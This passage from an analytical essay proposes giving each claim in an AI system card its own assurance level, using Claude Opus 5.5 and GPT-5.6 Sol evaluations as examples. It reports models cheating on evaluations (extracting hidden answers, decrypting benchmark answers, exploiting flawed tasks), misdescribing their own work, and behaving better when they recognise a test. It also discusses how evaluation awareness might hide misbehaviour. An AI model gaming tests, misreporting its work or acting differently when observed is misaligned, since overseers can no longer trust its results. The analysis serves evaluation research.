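| AI has caused no sustained doubling of the pace of development | Anthropic's own threshold | Internal measures of pace | METR tested related abilities but did not verify any threshold | Limited, and the conclusion might be unfavourable |
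| Misalignment risk is "low" | A judgement about "low" | The August risk report | METR's light review of that report in October | None |

### The reasons for the grades

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can complete long professional tasks by typing commands into a computer. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports Claude Opus 5.5's score alongside 57.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52.3 percent for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark has written scoring rules and each run leaves a record, so an assurance practitioner could check the score about as thoroughly as the electricity total in a sustainability report.

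The weapons claim has two parts, covering help with making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). Anthropic writes that it will "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision to apply safeguards. A practitioner could confirm that the company applied the same expanded biological safeguards as it had for two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

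"Not CB-2" is a claim about something the model can't do. Anthropic justifies it by saying that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept that model below the threshold. A sceptical practitioner would ask what happened to the other weaknesses, and would have to check the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. A limited assurance conclusion would then mean only that the practitioner had found nothing to suggest Anthropic misapplied its threshold, and the model could still be of some use to a weapons designer.

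How much assurance a practitioner could give on the claim about pace depends on its exact wording. Anthropic writes that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". A practitioner could recalculate those measures and perhaps give reasonable assurance on that sentence. But most readers will take it to mean that AI has not doubled the pace, and someone could establish that only by estimating how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI.

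The available tests don't help much. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the autonomy evaluations in the previous Opus card were "fully saturated", meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. He thought Anthropic was relying on impressions instead.

Anthropic adds that findings from external testing were consistent with its conclusion on pace. METR (2026) examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would now do so, and tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days. However, METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Since METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, a practitioner who examined this claim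 closely might not reach a clean conclusion.

For misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report, which it published before releasing Opus 5.5. A practitioner would therefore need evidence that the report's argument still held for the new model. METR's pre-release work doesn't provide that evidence, because METR did not assess the model's alignment.

The word "low" is the bigger obstacle. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on an assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. By September, the word for Opus 5.5 was "low". The change could reflect a riskier model, new evidence about the same kind of model, or a stricter use of the word, and suitable criteria would let a practitioner work out which. Such criteria are hard to write for a catastrophe that has never happened. Without them, a practitioner can't give even limited assurance,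 so the grade is "none". A practitioner could still give assurance on some of the evidence behind the conclusion, such as the number of incidents Anthropic recorded.

### Three claims inside one evaluation result

The word "reasonable" in the table's first row covers less than it may appear to. A reader who relies on an evaluation result to judge danger is relying on three separate claims:

- the developer computed the score as stated;
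- the test drew out the model's full ability;
- the score measures the risk that the reader cares about.

A practitioner can check the computation much as they would check an emissions total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer made 500 test runs and the model succeeded in 332, or 66.4 percent. The practitioner would trace a sample of runs back to their logs, confirm which version of the model produced them, and look for runs that the developer left out. If the developer had dropped 20 failed runs as technical faults, the score would rise to 332 out of 480, or 69.2 percent, so the reasons for dropping them matter.

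It is harder to establish whether a test drew out the model's full ability, because a failure can have many causes. The model may have needed more time or better tools, or it may have refused the task or deliberately done badly. In one evaluation in the card, on simulated covert influence campaigns, Anthropic dealt with refusals by testing a variant of the model with reduced safety training. That removes only one of the possible explanations for a low score. A score is therefore better evidence of a model's minimum ability than of its maximum.

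The developer also has more reason to try hard for a high score on a benchmark that attracts customers than on a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score means fewer restrictions. A practitioner should therefore be more sceptical about the developer's effort on tests for dangerous abilities, which matter most for safety.

Inferring the risk from the score takes expert judgement. A model might fail a laboratory-planning test and still save a trained chemist months of work, or pass it and be little help to someone without a laboratory. Even for ordinary work, according to Exame, Anthropic warned that differences in benchmark scores had become a less reliable guide to differences in real use.

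A high score can also mislead. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A practitioner could confirm that the answers and the total were correct, but in those cases the score didn't measure the model's ability to search.

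Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a related weakness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) raised the target score on one of its tasks, which had known flaws, and ran a later Anthropic model on it. The model exploited the flaws, for example by doing work outside the part of the program that the test timed. This was one modified task and a different model, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5's score is wrong, but it gives a practitioner a reason to read some of the successful runs as well as count them.

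In the author's judgement, the three claims about Opus 5.5's score would get different levels of assurance. The claim about the computation would get reasonable assurance, and the claim about full ability would get limited assurance at most. The claim linking the score to any particular danger would get none until somebody writes criteria for that link. Printing "reasonable assurance" beside 66.4 percent without saying which claim it covers would encourage readers to apply it to all three.

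### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Sometimes even the computation has no single right answer. METR measures a model's ability by its "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

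METR had to decide how to count these runs, and it published the result of each choice.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same test runs. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 67 percent if the testers leave those four runs out. Its time horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two.

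Each rule has an advantage. Counting cheating as failure keeps the number closer to what the test was meant to measure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills that could themselves be dangerous. Leaving those runs out avoids both problems, but here it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

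A practitioner could recalculate all three numbers and find no arithmetic error. The claim "11.3 hours, counting detected cheating as failure" could probably get reasonable assurance because it includes the counting rule, but "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours" could not, because the criteria for that claim remain unsettled. METR considers none of the numbers a robust measurement. Even with the rule stated, some judgement remains, since the testers have to detect the cheating first, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often cheating happens.

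The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has a similar problem with its two methods for calculating emissions from electricity, but companies can name the method they used and readers can look it up. AI testers could also name and publish their methods for measuring cheating. They would still need to agree on one method before anyone could compare developers' figures.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A practitioner who gave assurance on the time horizon alone would therefore have checked a number that contributed little to the safety conclusion. The measurement problem is likely to persist. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these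 capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### When a model recognises the test

Capability tests mostly measure what a model can do, while alignment tests are meant to predict what it will do when nobody is testing it. The value of an alignment test therefore depends on the model behaving much the same way whether or not it is being tested. A badly aligned model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it may produce the same clean result as a well-aligned one, so the result gives an assurer little help in telling them apart.

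Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which examines what the model does in simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that the model tried to get around its limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries. But according to Exame, Anthropic also saw signs that the model often suspected it was being tested.

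Anthropic has since measured this, using tools that read a model's internal activity and a second model that judges whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the second model found this influence in 36 percent of the audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, 32 percent for Opus 5 and 43 percent for the later Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

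The 36 percent would matter less if it were spread evenly over the scenarios. Suppose that in an audit of 2,000 scenarios, the model recognises 720 as tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it misbehaves in one of every 200 scenarios it doesn't recognise, the other 1,280 should produce about six bad actions. The chance of seeing none is about 0.2 percent, so a clean audit would still be strong evidence against misbehaviour at that rate.

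But the model may recognise some scenarios more readily than others. Those that tempt a model to do something terrible tend to be contrived, so they may be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognised every scenario in which it would otherwise misbehave, the remaining 1,280 would show no misbehaviour whether or not the model was safe. An assurer would need to know which scenarios the model recognised as well as how many.

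Awareness of a test can change what a model does. Peralice used a "honeypot", a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice added the line in only one environment and calls the work very tentative. The comparison did not include Opus 5.5, so its sensitivity to the line is unknown.

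Peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. The automated graders seemed to have flagged honest work by mistake until a closer reading showed that they were right. A practitioner who relied on the model's account of its own work could have dismissed the flags without checking further.

METR's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol makes good results even harder to interpret. METR found that model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On that reasoning, Opus 5.5's 85 percent improvement could reflect either better alignment or better concealment. An assurer shouldn't take this so far that every result counts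 as bad news. Better alignment is the simpler explanation, and Anthropic would be wrong to prefer a model that misbehaves. But the assurer needs evidence that separates the two explanations, and METR thinks a traditional test before release can't provide it, because getting that evidence would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Anthropic has some evidence of that kind, including readings of the model's internal activity and monitoring of how staff use its models. A practitioner could give assurance on whether the company carried out those checks as described well before anyone can give assurance on what the model would do unobserved.

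### Chains of claims

A developer reaches a safety conclusion by combining many smaller claims, and a high level of assurance on each doesn't automatically carry over to the whole. For example, an argument that a model falls short of CB-2 might need all four of these premises:

- the testers scored the model's answers correctly;
- the tests drew out its full ability;
- the weaknesses they found would also hold back a real weapons programme;
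- users couldn't overcome those weaknesses with other tools or expert help.

Suppose each of the four premises is 95 percent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. They may well be related, since a team that overlooks one problem may overlook another. Even then, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the four separate chances, which is 20 percent, so the chance that all four are true is at least 80 percent. It could be as high as 95 percent if the premises would all fail together.

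The chance that all the premises are true falls as an argument gets longer. With ten premises, each 95 percent likely, it is about 60 percent if they are independent and at least 50 percent even if they are not. To guarantee a 95 percent chance with only four premises, each would have to be 98.75 percent likely.

These figures give the chance that the argument holds. The conclusion could still be true if the argument failed, perhaps because the model has another weakness that nobody tested. That possibility is of little use to an assurer, who has to support a conclusion with evidence.

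Anthropic's four supporting claims about unknown severe misalignment each add to the case for the same conclusion, rather than forming a chain. One of them relies on the alignment assessment, which is weakened by the model's awareness that it is being tested. In the limitations of the August report, Anthropic says this awareness may be more common than it believes.

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic supports its claim about preventing catastrophic harm with a separate argument for each route to harm: reversible and irreversible threats from internal use, models that deliberately underperform across many tasks, and use by customers. All of these arguments must hold, because good protection on one route doesn't make up for poor protection on another. Before deciding how much checking the conclusion needs, an assurer would have to map which claims support each other and which must all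 hold.

As with the emissions intensity ratio, a conclusion should not get a higher assurance level than the weakest premise it depends on. Even if the scoring of the weapons tests got reasonable assurance, "not CB-2" would get limited assurance or below, because the other three premises rest on weaker evidence.

Barrett and co-authors (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in such an argument, using a safety case about a model's inability to help with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases in which people search systematically for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail. They had a panel of language models estimate probabilities for the premises at the bottom of the argument. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately and then revise their answers after seeing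 one another's reasons.

Barrett and co-authors found it hard to express confidence as a number, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. Their experience supports using the four-premise calculation to find weak points and being wary of publishing "81 percent" as a result. A panel of models is easier to rerun than a panel of people, but the models may share the same blind spots every time.

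A claim's level of assurance is separate from how confident a decision-maker should be that the claim is true. Readers of a system card would benefit from seeing the developer's own confidence in each claim and the assurer's level of assurance in separate columns.

### Separate conclusions in European platform audits

Auditors already reach dozens of separate conclusions in one report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with obligations such as explaining why the platform removed a post, keeping a public archive of advertisements and assessing the service's risks to society.

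For each obligation, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance and conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor also gives an overall opinion on the legal obligations, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform that failed one of 40 audited obligations would therefore receive the same overall opinion as a platform that failed 20, but readers could tell them apart by the individual conclusions.

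These audits show that separate conclusions are workable at scale, but they use the same level of assurance throughout. A graded system card would also vary the level, so readers would have to follow both the conclusion and the level of assurance for each claim.

The rule on failures suits a law, since a company has to obey all of it, but it would suit only some parts of a system card. A wrong Terminal-Bench score is little evidence of whether Anthropic's biological safeguards work, so it shouldn't decide the conclusion on weapons. If testers had scored the weapons tests wrongly, however, the conclusion "not CB-2" would lack a necessary premise. An assurer would do better to let a failure affect only the conclusions that depend on the failed claim.

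A published proposal to give every claim in a system card its own level of assurance is hard to find. The AI Assurance Levels apply one level to a whole audit. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation comes closer by recommending separate analyses of three subjects:

- alignment, including whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems;
- control, meaning whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without getting caught;
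- the acceleration of AI research inside the company.

METR divides the work by subject but doesn't assign limited or reasonable assurance to the parts. The division would still help anyone grading them, because each subject calls for different evidence. An assurer might test the control measures directly by having an agent attempt something forbidden, but might have no comparable test for alignment.

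### Objections to grading each claim

#### Misplaced trust

If a developer obtained reasonable assurance on its benchmark scores, readers could also place undeserved trust in its conclusion that misalignment risk is low. Sheldon's experiment with two assurance levels in one report could not rule out this spillover. The danger is greater in a system card because the easiest claims to check are often the least important for safety.

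The best reply is that ungraded documents already have this problem. In its launch post for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model, and in the next sentence it reports the model's record result on the alignment audit. A reader could easily assume METR had checked that result, but METR says it did not assess alignment. A "no assurance" label beside the result would correct that impression. This reply is persuasive only if the label appears wherever the claim does, including in the launch post, and most developers would be reluctant to accept that requirement.

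#### Selective grading

Companies may pay for assurance on flattering claims and leave the rest alone. For example, Anthropic could ask for assurance on the 85 percent fall in Opus 5.5's attempts to get around limits, but not on the system card's finding that, in agent tests without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Anthropic published both results, and nothing suggests that it plans to grade only one, but a less open developer might.

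A fixed list of claims would deal with much of this. If every developer had to state an assurance level for each claim on the same list, even if that level was "none", gaps would be visible, as they are under SEBI's list of indicators. The list would need regular changes because tests become saturated and new dangers appear. Developers would also lobby over what it contained, and could weaken the wording of a listed claim until it was easy to support. The assurer would therefore need the right to object to the wording, as a practitioner can when a company's tone is misleading.

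#### False precision

Grades may look more precise than the evidence supports. Another author could reasonably give "not CB-2" no assurance, arguing that the threshold leaves too much to judgement. If competent assurers regularly disagreed, the grades would depend more on the choice of assurer than on the claim.

Accountants face a milder version of this problem, because limited assurance covers a range of assurance. They respond by describing the work they did. AI assurers could do the same and keep to the two existing levels plus "none". They could also refuse to grade any claim that lacks usable criteria. That would leave some of the most important conclusions ungraded, which is uncomfortable but accurate. The objection is much stronger against numerical scores or a long scale of grades, because nobody has shown that assurers could apply them consistently.

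#### Cost and delay

Outside checking takes time that developers may not want to give. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are dated 24 July, 1 September and 22 September, gaps of 39 and 21 days. METR's investigation of research acceleration took about 11 weeks. If an assurer had to examine every claim that deeply, either releases would slow down or the assurance would arrive after a newer model had replaced the one it described.

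Grading claim by claim may reduce the cost of assurance, because the assurer can concentrate on a few claims and leave the rest at a lower level or none. Some work would also carry over between models. If an assurer had tested Anthropic's scoring software in July, it could check only the changes in September, provided the company had kept good records of them. The savings would be smallest for alignment, where each new model may behave differently and recognise more of the tests. Delay also matters more for some claims. Assurance of a benchmark score can wait a month, but assurance of a claim that a model can't help design new weapons is most useful to the public before the model goes on sale.
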